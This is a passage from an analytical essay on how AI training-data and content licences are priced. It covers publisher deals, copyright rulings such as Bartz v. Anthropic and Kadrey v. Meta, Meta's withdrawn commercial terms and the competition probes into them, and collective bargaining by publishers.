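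Oderinwale and Kazlauskas used public announcements, company filings and media reports for their table of 24 deals from 2020 to 2025. They also noted whether each deal was exclusive and whether creators received anything, and they distinguish five pricing mechanisms:

| Mechanism | What the buyer pays for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Per-unit pricing | Each book, song or minute of video | Video footage at $1 to $4 a minute |
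| Aggregate licensing | Access to a whole archive or feed for a fixed time | Reddit's feed of users' posts |
| Service-based pricing | Labelling or cleaning of existing data | Scale AI's annotation |
| Commissioning | New material made to order | Mercor's expert-written data |
| Open commons | Nothing, because the data is free | Common Crawl |

The paper also describes people giving up rights to their data in exchange for a free service. It labels two different mechanisms as the fifth, including this one, so it describes six in total. Free data in the open commons limits what publishers can charge for anything similar, even if they never contribute to the commons.

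Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call their picture incomplete but representative, though it is hard to see how they could know it is representative. Companies like to announce large deals, and publicly traded companies must disclose important sources of revenue to investors, whereas a small publisher's contract may never become public. Neither list includes offers that publishers turned down, which would be some of the best evidence about fallbacks.

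The lists also give different figures for what may be the same deals. Jia and colleagues put HarperCollins's price at $2,500 per book, and Oderinwale and Kazlauskas put it at $5,000, apparently because the lower figure is the author's half. For the academic publisher Wiley, the figures are $44 million and $23 million, perhaps for different contracts. A publisher that took either figure as the going rate could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

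Undisclosed terms can matter as much as the price. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list News Corp's deal with OpenAI as exclusive and say this earned a premium. But Davies (2026) reports in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* that News Corp signed a three-year deal with Meta in March 2026, less than two years into its five-year OpenAI contract. Any exclusivity must therefore be narrow enough to let News Corp sell to one of OpenAI's main competitors.

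Licensing terms can stay private even when there is a lawsuit. In September 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make OpenAI and Anthropic hand over licensing evidence to authors and publishers suing Meta, the copyright tracking site PayAuthors reported in *Magistrate judge denies bid by authors and publishers suing Meta* (2026).

### Deals with a known price

The table below lists one priced deal for each of five kinds of content, from Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, and adds Condé Nast's recent deal with Meta.

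| Seller | Buyer | Rights | Duration | Payment | Creators' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp (2024) | OpenAI | News archive and other content from titles including The Wall Street Journal | 5 years | Over $250 million, partly in credits for OpenAI's products | Nothing directly |
| Reddit (2024) | Google | Users' posts, for search and training | Not listed | About $60 million a year | Nothing |
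| HarperCollins (2024) | Microsoft | Training on non-fiction books, with limits on verbatim output | Not listed | $5,000 per title | Half |
| Shutterstock (2021–24) | Meta, OpenAI, Google, Apple | Images, video and metadata | Several years | $25–30 million per deal | Some, through a royalty fund |
| SourceAudio (2025) | ElevenLabs, Music.AI | Training on pre-cleared songs | Several years | $10 million | Some, amount not listed |
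| Condé Nast (2026) | Meta | Undisclosed | Several years | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

The creators' share seems to depend largely on who holds the rights. Book authors usually keep their copyright, so a publisher often needs their permission to sell a new kind of licence. A newspaper typically owns what its staff write, and Reddit's users grant it broad rights when they sign up. Jia and colleagues write that Reddit had sold data licences worth $203 million by early 2024 and paid nothing to the volunteers who wrote the posts. Le Monde, an exception among newspapers, gives its journalists 25 percent of its AI revenue, which Oderinwale and Kazlauskas attribute to pressure from the journalists' union.

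The Condé Nast deal became public only because the company's departing chief executive, Roger Lynch, mentioned it at an internal meeting of about 5,000 people. Meta had signed seven similar deals in December 2025, with publishers including CNN, Fox News and People Inc. An executive at People Inc. described its contract as "all-you-can-eat", meaning that Meta pays a flat fee however much it uses. If Meta's assistant draws on People's recipes twice as often, People earns half as much per use. But a flat fee also protects the publisher if hardly anybody asks for a recipe, so it isn't necessarily a bad bargain.

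Some of the prices suggest that buyers see little difference between works. Freepik, an image library, licensed about 200 million pictures for roughly $6 million, or 3 cents each. HarperCollins's $5,000 per title is higher, but it is the same for every title. Either Microsoft expected the books to be about equally useful, or neither side could tell which were worth more.

### What the law does to the price

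American copyright law lets people use protected work without permission when the use is fair. Courts weigh four factors, including whether the use is transformative (does something different from the original) and whether it harms the market for the original. If training is fair use, a developer doesn't need a licence, so the developer's fallback, F, depends on what it expects a court to decide.

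Suppose unlicensed use of an archive is worth 100 to a developer, and losing in court would cost it 150 in damages, legal fees and retraining. If its chance of losing is 40 percent, the expected cost is 60, so F is 40. With V at 100, s at 10 and an even split, the bargaining formula gives a price of 35. If the chance of losing is only 10 percent, F rises to 85 and the price drops to 12.5, even though the archive is just as useful and the number of developers is the same.

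With these figures, the price is 5 plus 0.75 for every percentage point of legal risk. Below about 7 percent there is no deal, because the expected cost of a lawsuit is less than the 10 the publisher needs to make licensing worthwhile. An especially risk-averse developer would pay more than the formula gives. Kelly expects OpenAI to settle with The New York Times for this sort of reason, since it will want the case resolved before it goes public.

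### Bartz v. Anthropic

The largest payment to authors so far came from a case the developer had partly won. Thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024, and in mid-2025 Judge William Alsup found that training on copyrighted books was legal but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of them from pirate websites. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, according to the Associated Press's *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026).

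Another judge gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. By then, authors or publishers had claimed 91 percent of the books. The official Anthropic Copyright Settlement website said the first payments, about 70 percent of each award, would go out in the week of 23 November. The rest depends on Anthropic's final payment into the fund. Two law firms are still contesting their exclusion from $101 million in lawyers' fees, according to Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*.

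Anthropic paid $3,000 a book because of piracy, so that figure isn't the market price of training on a book, even though HarperCollins got a similar amount, $5,000. A court can award between $750 and $150,000 for each work that someone wilfully copies, so 482,000 books could have cost Anthropic from about $360 million to $72 billion. Under Alsup's reasoning, a developer that buys an ordinary copy can train on it without a licence, so its alternative to a licensing deal is to pay the shop price, perhaps $30. Anthropic seems to be using this alternative, as it has acquired physical texts for training.

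### Kadrey v. Meta

In June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that Meta's training on books by thirteen authors was also fair use, but he left more room for later plaintiffs. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) explains that Chhabria considered the training highly transformative, so the authors had to win decisively on market harm, and they had produced no evidence of it. Chhabria was sympathetic to a theory called market dilution, in which large numbers of AI-written books take sales from human authors even if none of them copies a particular original. An author who could document such losses might win a similar case.

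Meta downloaded pirated books through BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also upload pieces of it to others, and the court has yet to decide the authors' claim that this made Meta a distributor. Meta argues that the uploading was part of a fair use, according to Van der Sar's *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense*. The authors have also asked for permission to appeal the ruling on training (Law360, *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*). Chhabria has scheduled the first trial in a group of related cases for 3 May 2027, after a February hearing that could decide some claims without a trial (PayAuthors, *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3*, 2026).

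These two rulings suggest that a developer that obtained its books legally is unlikely to lose a lawsuit over training on them. It could still lose, because neither ruling binds other judges and an appeals court could reverse them.

### The New York Times and the Justice Department

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and other news publishers have since joined the litigation. As of 2 November 2026, both sides were waiting for Judge Sidney Stein to decide whether the main questions needed a trial, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works. Even at $750 per work, damages would total $8.1 billion if the court found that OpenAI had infringed all of them and counted each one separately.

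The US Justice Department took OpenAI's side on 1 September 2026 in a statement of interest, which a court may consider but doesn't have to follow. *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* (Albanese, 2026) reports that the department called training highly transformative and called Chhabria's market dilution theory "deeply flawed". The department also argued that if training required licences, only the largest technology companies could afford them, which would create an oligopoly in AI models. It took no position on whether a licensing system would be workable.

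The concern about small developers is reasonable, especially if publishers charge everyone the same flat fee. But the department's solution would not help the people who sell training data. If training is free, F equals V and publishers have nothing to sell, however many developers there are. ABC News' *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case* (2026) includes a statement from the Times replying that AI companies could pay fairly and still thrive.

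The department was more cautious about what models produce. It conceded that an output might not be transformative if it reconstructs and spreads a copyrighted work. OpenAI says such outputs are very rare. Its expert found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, about one in 830,000, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That count doesn't cover close summaries, which people could also read instead of visiting the newspaper.

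The publishers argue that fetching their articles to answer a question isn't fair use either, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). Rijo reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, filed a brief supporting neither side. The foundation argues that OpenAI's training was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not.

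### From training to answers

Publishers are increasingly licensing their content for use when an AI system answers a question, which is harder to defend in court than training. By Kelly's count of 99 deals, the vast majority of deals in 2024 included training. Roughly 40 to 50 percent now emphasise training, and answer-time licences are catching up. The comparison probably exaggerates the change, since a deal can include training without emphasising it.

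The legal difference alone could produce a shift like this. If a developer sees a 10 percent chance of losing in court over training and a 40 percent chance over answers, and each use is worth 100, then with the earlier figures it would pay 12.5 for a training licence and 35 for an answer-time licence. Pachal (2026) adds in *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price* that uncertainty discourages anyone from building a market for training data, since a court might soon declare the data free to use.

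Evidence from the Times case may further increase the legal risk of chatbot answers. Pachal reports that Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, wrote internally that its products "are largely substitutive, period", and that Microsoft's chief executive testified that chatbots had replaced some visits to original sources. Both statements are relevant to whether chatbots harm the publishers' market. The authors in Kadrey had no evidence of market harm.

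Answer-time licences also make more commercial sense for news, which is hardest to replace while it is fresh. The publisher can keep charging for new articles and withhold them if the developer doesn't pay. Some sellers want customers as well as money. Yelp's deal with OpenAI adds a button to ChatGPT's answers that lets someone looking for a plumber ask for a quote, and Kelly expects the Times to seek something similar for its subscriptions, games and recipes.

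Training rights are still part of negotiations. Google, which has additional leverage over publishers through its search engine, was seeking broader rights that would let it train on their content, according to MediaPost's *Google Looks To Reportedly Broaden Publisher Licensing Deals* (2026). For a developer already paying for access, adding training rights to the contract is a cheap way to remove a legal risk.

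### Scraped copies for sale

A developer that wants current articles can also buy them from companies other than the publisher. Exa, Parallel and Tavily collect web pages on a large scale and sell the results to AI companies, advertising agencies, investment firms and other publishers. Pachal cites an estimate that this market is worth about $1 billion, very little of which reaches newsrooms. He treats it as proof that people will pay for content that AI systems retrieve when they answer a question. It is only partial proof, because some of the money pays for finding, cleaning and delivering the pages, which most publishers don't do.

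Scraping firms that resell a publisher's text lower the price the publisher can ask. If a scraping firm will supply the same passages for 15 and the developer sees no legal risk in buying them, F is 85 and the publisher's price is 12.5. Blocking the scrapers would help, but many ignore instructions not to scrape. DataDome, which sells bot protection, measured a 185 percent rise in scraping in a year.

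Lawsuits could make scraped copies more expensive. A judge has allowed Reddit's case against Perplexity to continue, finding it plausible that Perplexity conspired to get around access controls using outside scraping firms. News Corp is suing the browser company Brave, which it accuses of scraping its work and selling it to AI companies. *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) lists both cases. If the lawsuits succeed, resellers will have to charge enough to cover the legal risk or buy licences themselves.

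### Why large publishers get the offers

A threat to sue gives a licensor more bargaining power if the licensor can afford to carry it out. Suppose a large publisher and a local newspaper have equally useful archives. The publisher would certainly sue, the newspaper has a one in ten chance of suing, and either would win 40 percent of the time. The developer has a 40 percent chance of losing to the publisher, so it offers 35 and they reach a deal. Its chance of losing to the newspaper is only 4 percent, for an expected cost of 6. That is less than the 10 the newspaper needs, so the newspaper gets no deal.

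Negotiation costs have a similar effect. If a contract takes $50,000 worth of lawyers' time, a developer won't license an archive worth $20,000, even if the owner asks for very little. Kelly thinks medium-sized publishers are worst off. Large publishers have lawyers and small ones mostly want chatbots to mention them, but a regional newspaper group may need licensing income and have nobody to negotiate it.

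The available cases fit this explanation. The Brazilian newspaper Folha sued OpenAI, then settled by signing an agreement with it. More than 30 American local newspaper companies, with 400 titles between them, are now suing and can share the cost of a case that few could pay for alone. The Anthropic settlement covered thousands of authors who would probably never have sued by themselves. Joint licensing could reduce the cost of negotiating in the same way.

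Large publishers differ in how much they are paid as well as in whether they sue. OpenAI's deal with the publisher of The Times of India could be worth about $5 million a year, and its deal with the Indian Express Group $3 million, according to a trade report that Tobitt cites. Neither is a small company, but News Corp gets ten times as much as the Times of India's publisher. OpenAI may earn less from an Indian reader than from an American one.

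Experience with earlier deals also helps a publisher bargain. Kelly thinks the Times was quick to sue because it had learned what its content was worth from an earlier $100 million deal with Google. Most publishers have no such figure to compare an offer with, while OpenAI knows the terms of every licence it has signed.

### Few buyers, or little they need to buy

Low licence prices could mean that a few developers are using buyer power, or that most content is easy to replace or legally free. If prices are low because there are few buyers, more developers entering the market should push prices up, at least for content that a developer wants to keep from its rivals. But if a dozen sites offer an adequate enchilada recipe, or the law lets everyone train on all of them, new developers would have the same good alternatives to buying a licence as existing ones, and would pay just as little.

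Jia and colleagues favour the first explanation, pointing out that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Perplexity account for more than 40 percent of the known deals. But a developer that uses everything without paying doesn't appear in their list. OpenAI's 24 deals may show that it was more willing to pay than its competitors, or more worried about lawsuits.

News Corp's two contracts are a rough test of how much the law affects price. OpenAI agreed to pay about $50 million a year in May 2024, before the rulings in Bartz and Kadrey. Meta agreed to pay up to $50 million a year in March 2026, nine months after it won on training in Kadrey. If News Corp had mainly been selling protection from a lawsuit over training, Meta should have paid much less. Meta was probably also paying for something else, such as current news for its assistant. The comparison is loose because Meta's figure is a maximum,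 OpenAI's includes credits, and both companies might be paying far less than the news is worth to them.

A price of $50 million is also weak evidence of how hard a buyer had to bargain. Kelly notes that licensing revenue is almost pure profit, because the journalists have already written the articles. He suggests that $50 million could be more than most of News Corp's publications earn in profit. A seller with such low costs may accept a price far below what the articles are worth to the buyer and still be pleased with it.

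Replaceability and fair use explain the low prices of ordinary training text at least as well as buyer power does. Fan and colleagues could remove every news publisher from a training set without lowering their small models' average scores, and two judges have found training lawful. Buyer power more plausibly explains low prices for fresh reporting that models use when answering questions, because such reporting is harder to replace and the developers' legal defence is weaker. Pachal finds that most developers still show little interest in paying for it. But the resellers alone may be enough to explain these low prices.

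Judge Stein's decision could help settle the question. If the court finds that training on articles is lawful but fetching them for answers is not, licences for training alone should become cheaper and licences for fetching more expensive. If developers then had to pay for articles and still paid very little for exclusive reporting, neither legal free use nor easy substitutes could explain the low price.

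## When the AI developer also controls access to an audience

Meta and Google pay some publishers for content. They also send readers to publishers, Meta through Facebook and Instagram and Google through its search engine. A publisher that turns down a licence loses only the fee with most AI developers, but with Meta or Google it may also have to worry about losing readers.

### What refusing can cost

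In the bargaining formula, price = s + b(V − F − s), s is the publisher's fallback, and a threat to the publisher's traffic lowers it. If V is 100, F is 20, s is 10 and the split is even (b = 0.5), the price is 45. If the publisher would also lose traffic worth 30 by refusing the deal, s falls to −20 and the price falls to 30, even though the content is as useful as before and the number of buyers hasn't changed.

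The platform may also lose. If people spend less time on Facebook once their local paper is gone, Meta earns less from advertising and its own fallback, F, gets worse. With an even split, equal losses offset each other, so if each side would lose 30, F drops to −10 and the price returns to 45. A platform therefore gains bargaining power only if the publisher would lose more than the platform would, which is likely when the publisher is one newspaper among thousands.

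With these figures, a publisher that can negotiate will give its content away only if it would lose traffic worth 90 by refusing. But platforms usually post the same terms for every business and don't negotiate. The publisher's share of the gain, b, is then zero, and the price is s. The platform gets the content for free if the publisher would lose traffic worth more than 10 by refusing.

### Meta's terms for publishers

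Meta's Commercial Terms apply to any organisation that runs a Facebook page, an Instagram account or a WhatsApp channel for business, even if it never buys an advert. Kubicki (2026), in *Meta Commercial Terms allow AI crawling from Oct 30*, notes that the March 2024 version had no clause about crawling websites. Only Meta's separate terms for advertisers had one, and it covered advertisers' own sites.

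On 15 October 2026, Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, reported that Meta planned to introduce new Commercial Terms on 30 October. News/Media Alliance's *An Open Letter to Mark Zuckerberg* (2026), a protest on behalf of more than 2,000 American publishers, sets out the main clauses. The terms would let Meta run crawlers and other automated tools on any site "associated with your products or services". Meta could also crawl sites made available through users' activity on its platforms, which the alliance took to include any article a reader shared. It could create "test credentials", meaning accounts of its own that might get it past a registration page. Meta declined to tell Nieman Lab whether it would use them on paywalls.

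Meta could then use the material to develop and improve its products, including its AI assistant. If someone else, such as a freelance photographer whose picture appeared in an article, sued over that material, the publisher would have to cover Meta's costs. Meta offered no payment. Continuing to use a business account counted as consent, and a publisher that objected had to stop using Meta's products commercially.

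That consent could have been valuable to Meta even for articles it could already copy. In the earlier example of an archive worth 100, a 40 percent chance of losing a lawsuit left the developer with a fallback of 40. If the publisher has agreed to the use by contract, the chance of losing falls towards zero and the fallback, F, rises towards 100, so the publisher has nothing left to sell. If courts enforced them, the terms could have hurt publishers by raising F as well as lowering s.

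In the Associated Press report *Meta delays new business terms after outcry over potential web scraping* (The Free Speech Center, 2026), Maria Pallante, who heads the Association of American Publishers, argued that by asking for permission, Meta was implicitly acknowledging that it needed to. The request is weak evidence of that, because a company that doesn't think it needs permission may still ask for it to avoid a dispute.

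Meta spokesman Andy Stone wrote on 16 October that the company wanted accurate information about products for sale on other websites when it recommended adverts and content, and that the update was "not about scraping news sites". Meta also said it wasn't changing how it used crawlers. This explanation is plausible for shopping sites, because adverts should show current prices. But the clause also covered newspapers, and it wasn't limited to prices and stock.

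Also on 16 October, Meta deleted the word "train" from the terms and limited its use of the material to "advertising and business products". James Grimmelmann, a law professor, thought the new wording was "still broad enough to drive a truck through". Meta added that publishers could still block its crawlers. The alliance says this isn't practical, because publishers generally have to admit Meta's advertising crawler for their Facebook adverts to work, and the terms didn't limit how Meta could use the pages that crawler collected.

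On 23 October, Meta moved the start date to 20 November. Some publishers decided to leave. Two local papers, Fjell-Ljom in Røros, Norway, and McKinley Park News in the United States, announced their departure (Brooker, 2026, *Meta ‘holding publishers over a barrel’, says News Media Association chief*).

Ten Norwegian media companies, including Schibsted and the broadcasters NRK and TV 2, asked Oslo District Court to stop Meta's new terms, according to Colliander's *Schibsted och NRK drar Meta inför rätta* (2026). The Associated Press puts the number of companies at 180. ABC Nyheter's *Norske medier vant fram med krav mot Meta i retten* (2026) reported that on 28 October the court temporarily barred Meta from introducing the changes. The chair of the Norwegian publishers' association, speaking for the winning side, said the court had agreed that Meta was dominant and the terms were unreasonable.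 The order applies only until a court has fully assessed whether the terms are legal.

Meta paused the new terms the same day and promised to consult publishers. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an investigation anyway on 30 October. The CMA (2026) wrote that Meta may be imposing unfair conditions on thousands of British businesses that rely on it to reach customers. Meta replied that there were "no grounds" for an investigation, according to Reuters, as cited in *CMA opens Meta investigation over use of publishers’ content for AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). The CMA has not found that Meta broke the law.

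*Meta pulls down controversial terms of service* (Tameez, 2026) reports that Meta removed the proposed terms from its website on 5 November and postponed them indefinitely. By then, a Brazilian court had temporarily blocked them. On 18 November, Meta announced a three-stage consultation. It expects to show publishers and regulators a new draft in early 2027 and has set no start date, according to 日本時事新聞's *メタ、商用利用規約の改定を保留したまま報道機関と協議 改定案は2027年初めに提示* (2026).

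The pause leaves Meta's older terms in place. Southern (2026) points out in *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* that the existing advertiser terms already let Meta crawl advertisers' websites and use the material for training. A newspaper that buys Facebook adverts to find subscribers may therefore have agreed to similar terms long before October.

### Google's AI answers and the opt-out

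Google increasingly puts an AI-written answer above the links in its search results. Someone who wants to know why a bridge is closed can read the answer without visiting the website of the local newspaper that reported the reason. The newspaper then gets no fee, although Google's answer may rely on its reporting.

For a long time, publishers couldn't easily keep their work out of Google's AI answers in search. Google let them exclude their pages from training for its Gemini models, but that setting didn't cover search answers. A publisher could stay out of those only by also hiding its preview text in ordinary results or by leaving Google Search altogether. Leaving would cost most publishers far more than losing a licensing deal.

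In June 2026, Google introduced a worldwide opt-out from its AI search features that doesn't affect a site's ordinary ranking. *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google announced the opt-out on the day the UK ordered it to offer one. A publisher that opts out can still lose readers, because its site disappears from the part of the page that people see first.

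To take invented figures, suppose a newspaper used to get 100 visits a day from people searching for a story. Now Google answers the question itself, and the paper gets 60 visits if Google cites it. If the paper opts out, it gets only 55, because Google can still write the answer from other papers' reports. If every paper opted out, Google would have nothing to write from, and each might get its 100 visits back. But a paper that expects the others to stay in does better by staying in too. This problem arises with any story that several outlets have covered.

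In December 2025, the European Commission opened a competition case about Google's use of publishers' and YouTube creators' content for AI. In July 2026, it sent publishers a questionnaire, with answers due by 28 August. The Commission asked whether they planned to use the opt-out and what would persuade them to. It also asked about Google's decision in May to merge its two AI search products, AI Overviews and AI Mode.

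A low number of opt-outs would be hard to interpret. Publishers might stay in because they value the visits they get from links in AI answers, or because opting out alone would lose them readers without protecting anything. Asking publishers what they would do if their competitors also opted out would help distinguish these reasons, as would comparing the traffic of publishers that opted out with that of similar publishers that didn't.

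Even an opt-out with no penalty would give publishers only the right to refuse. It would bring s back up to 10, but Google would still pay only if it wanted the content enough. If other papers' reports get Google to 95 of a possible 100, then F and s add up to 105, more than the 100 available, and there is no deal. A publisher with an exclusive investigation would be in a better position because other papers' reports would be a weaker substitute.

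French publishers have asked for payment more directly. In August 2026 one of their trade associations complained to the Autorité de la concurrence, the French competition regulator. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay* that the publishers want the regulator to treat Google as it treated Meta in July, when it told Meta to draw up a payment plan and return to negotiations. France fined Google in an earlier dispute over paying for news extracts, so the publishers are asking the regulator to extend an existing duty to cover AI answers.

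In the United States, publishers have relied on private lawsuits. Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone and Variety, sued Google in September 2025, alleging that it makes publishers supply content for AI answers as a condition of appearing in search. Penske has one advantage over anyone who might sue Meta, because a federal judge ruled in 2024 that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search. When the Associated Press reported on Meta's terms on 3 November, there did not appear to be any American lawsuits over them, though senators from both parties had asked Meta to withdraw the terms.

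### What a competition case has to prove

The British case against Meta falls under Chapter II of the Competition Act 1998, which prohibits the abuse of a dominant position, so an unfair contract alone would not break it. Rijo (2026), in *Meta faces UK probe over planned terms to use publishers' content*, explains that the CMA must show that Meta is dominant in some British market before it can consider whether the terms are an abuse.

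The CMA hasn't said which market it has in mind. Meta would probably not be dominant in a market for buying news content, where it would be one of several customers, but it would be much stronger in a market for reaching people on social media. The CMA found in an earlier study that Facebook had market power in both social media and display advertising. That finding helps the CMA's case, but a firm can have some market power without being dominant, and the CMA will need current evidence.

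An AI developer's dominance over an audience gives it bargaining power when publishers depend on that audience. A newspaper that gets 40 percent of its visits from Facebook can hardly refuse Meta's terms, while one that gets 2 percent may lose little by leaving. Visits alone can understate this dependence, since a newspaper may get few readers from ordinary posts but most of its new subscribers from Facebook adverts. The best evidence would be how visits and subscriptions changed at the newspapers that left.

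The CMA would then have to show that the terms were unfair. Such cases often depend on whether a platform needs a condition to provide its service, and whether the condition goes further than necessary. Google must crawl an article to include it in search results, and Meta must fetch a page to show a preview of a shared link, but neither needs to use the article in an AI product to do this. Meta would have a stronger argument for a clause that let it check prices in online shops than for one covering every use that might improve its advertising products.

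The effects are harder to prove because the new terms never came into force, so publishers haven't yet lost any licensing income that the CMA could measure. But the CMA can look at whether Meta has been paying for similar rights, as its contract with News Corp suggests. If Meta stopped renewing such licences after introducing the terms, that would be good evidence that it had used its platforms to get the content free.

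The CMA's case page, *Suspected abuse of a dominant position in relation to Meta's commercial terms* (2026), covers the terms Meta already has in force as well as the proposed revisions. The regulator expects to gather evidence until January 2027, after which it could drop the case or set out formal objections for Meta to answer. It can also impose temporary measures if businesses face serious damage in the meantime. An earlier CMA case about Meta's use of advertising data ended without a ruling on whether the company had broken the law. The regulator instead accepted binding promises from Meta in its *Decision to accept binding commitments offered by Meta* (2023).

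Britain can deal with Google more directly because a newer law lets the CMA give a very powerful technology company "strategic market status" and then set rules for its conduct without first proving an abuse. The CMA gave Google this status in general search in October 2025, and the order about AI answers followed. Meta doesn't have the status, so the CMA has to prove an abuse first, which is slower. The CMA's board will consider the next candidates for the status in spring 2027.

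In addition to its Google case, the European Commission has opened one against Meta over generative AI. *AI tools under the antitrust spotlight*, a note on the two cases by the law firm Macfarlanes, describes the Digital Markets Act, the EU's advance rules for large platforms, as poorly suited to these problems. If so, the Commission, like the CMA with Meta, would have to prove dominance and abuse case by case.

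### Readers as payment

The platforms' best defence is that publishers already get something in return. Facebook and Google send them readers without charging for each visit, and publishers could be seen as letting the platforms use their content in exchange. Publishers can refuse this arrangement, as the two newspapers that left Facebook did.

To test this defence, suppose the platform's traffic is worth 30 to a publisher and the other earlier figures stay the same.

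| Arrangement | Licence fee, or value of withholding the content | Traffic | Total for the publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform negotiates a licence separately from traffic | 45 | 30 | 75 |
| The publisher loses its traffic if it refuses a licence | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| The platform buys a licence but sends no traffic | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| The publisher must license for free to keep its traffic | 0 | 30 | 30 |
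| The publisher refuses and leaves | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The defence is fairly strong when the platform still pays for a licence. The publisher gets 60, more than the 45 it would get from a buyer that sent it no readers. Tying traffic to the licence still costs the publisher 15, but a platform could argue that it deserves some reward for building the audience.

Under a free licence, by contrast, the publisher gets 30, less than it would get from an ordinary buyer with no platform. It still accepts, because it would get only 10 if it left. So we can't conclude that the terms are fair just because nearly everyone stays, or because a few leave. Fjell-Ljom may have left because it had little Facebook traffic to lose, or because its editors cared more about the principle than the money.

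The table assumes that the platform would pay 45 if it couldn't threaten the publisher's traffic. It probably wouldn't pay that much for ordinary news that is easy to replace or legally free to use. A publisher of such news could hope for little beyond the traffic, so it would lose little by granting a free licence. Tying traffic to a licence does the most harm to publishers whose work is hard to replace.

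Traffic is also an unreliable form of payment, because the platform decides how much of it to send. A publisher might let Google use its articles in exchange for 100 visits a day and find a year later that Google's answers had cut the number to 60. A licence with a fixed fee would at least oblige Google to keep paying. To address this risk, the Norwegian publishers are demanding, among other things, that Meta promise that publishers who reject its new terms won't become less visible on its platforms.

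### Creators who can't negotiate

Individual creators have accepted similar terms for years. Meta can already train its models on public posts by ordinary Facebook and Instagram users, although people in the European Union can object under data protection law. X changed its terms in November 2024 to cover AI training.

YouTube goes further than most because it also limits who else can use the videos. When the European Commission opened its Google case, it objected that people who upload videos must let Google use them without payment for purposes that include training AI. YouTube's rules also bar rival developers from training their models on the videos. If the Commission is right, this is a form of foreclosure, because Google gets a large collection of video for free and its competitors can't simply copy it.

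A creator can still sell the original files elsewhere. Developers have paid $1 to $4 a minute for footage, so 100 hours might bring in $6,000 to $24,000 if a buyer wanted it all. That is real income for someone with a lot of unusual footage, but it doesn't help them get anything from Google, which already has permission to use whatever they upload.

Leaving a platform is also harder for a YouTuber than for a newspaper. A newspaper that leaves Facebook keeps its website, its archive and its subscribers' email addresses. A YouTuber can post the same videos on another site, but loses the subscribers, the recommendations and the share of advertising revenue. Someone who earns $4,000 a month on YouTube and could earn $500 elsewhere would give up $3,500 a month to keep their videos out of Google's models. Losing one channel would barely affect YouTube, so its bargaining position would stay the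 same.

Publishers took only three weeks to get Meta to withdraw its new terms, at least for now. They had trade associations, lawyers and the attention of politicians, and the Norwegian association's member newspapers account for about 97 percent of the country's newspaper circulation. Someone who runs a cooking channel with 20,000 subscribers has no comparable way to object, and would probably lose more by leaving the platform than by accepting its terms.

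The Commission's case covers YouTube creators as well as publishers, so it could help her without any action on her part. If it led Google to let people upload videos without agreeing to AI training, she could refuse the training and keep her audience. Google still might not pay her for agreeing, since YouTube has plenty of other cooking videos.

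## Collective bargaining, intermediaries and required payment

If every cooking channel on YouTube jointly refused to let Google train on its videos, Google would have to pay the channels or train without their videos. The earlier example of ten similar publishers illustrates how much that could matter.

The ten publishers' archives are worth 99.9 together, but each adds only 0.1 to the other nine. If the publishers negotiate separately, each gets half of that 0.1, for a total of about 0.5. If they negotiate as a bloc, the developer cannot use the other nine archives when one publisher refuses, so its fallback, F, drops from 99.8 to 0. An even split then gives the bloc about 50, or 5 per publisher, which is a hundred times what each would get separately.

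### Why a bloc is hard to hold together

A developer has a good reason to tempt one member away. A single archive is worth 50 on its own, so a developer that has signed one publisher has an F of 50 when it bargains with the other nine, and their joint price falls from 50 to 25. The developer could give the defector half of that saving, 12.5, when staying in the bloc would have earned the publisher 5. A smaller offer then works on the next member:

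| Publishers that have already left | Each remaining member's share | Offer to the next one to leave |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.6 |

Members of a bargaining bloc always earn more by leaving than by staying, so the bloc needs a way to bind them, such as a contract that gives it exclusive rights to license their work.

Outsiders can weaken a bloc even if no publisher defects. If companies that resell scraped pages can supply material worth 90, F is 90 and all ten publishers together get about 5. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *SPUR releases AI content tracking standard, invites tech firms to advisory board* that AI companies can already get publishers' material quickly with free credits from scraping services such as Exa and Parallel, while negotiating for permission takes much longer. If the law lets developers copy the articles for free,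 the bloc gets nothing even if it stays united.

### The case for bargaining over information

*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) makes a broader argument for organising. Information is expensive to produce and almost free to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero. Societies have dealt with this through copyright, patents, secrecy, public funding and monopolies. It also helped that information was hard to use, since a company might have subscribed to every chemistry journal and still lacked the people to find anything profitable in them.

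Vincent and colleagues expect AI to remove much of that difficulty. Once anyone can analyse all public information, those with the most money to act on it gain the most, and others have less reason to publish. In the extreme case, which the paper calls a "capital singularity", a few actors, or even just one, end up with most of the financial and informational power.

As a remedy, Vincent and colleagues propose data intermediaries, organisations that would bargain on behalf of many data suppliers over pay, permitted uses and reporting. The researchers also argue that people supply better data when they have a stake in the result, and that to test models, auditors need some information that developers haven't trained on.

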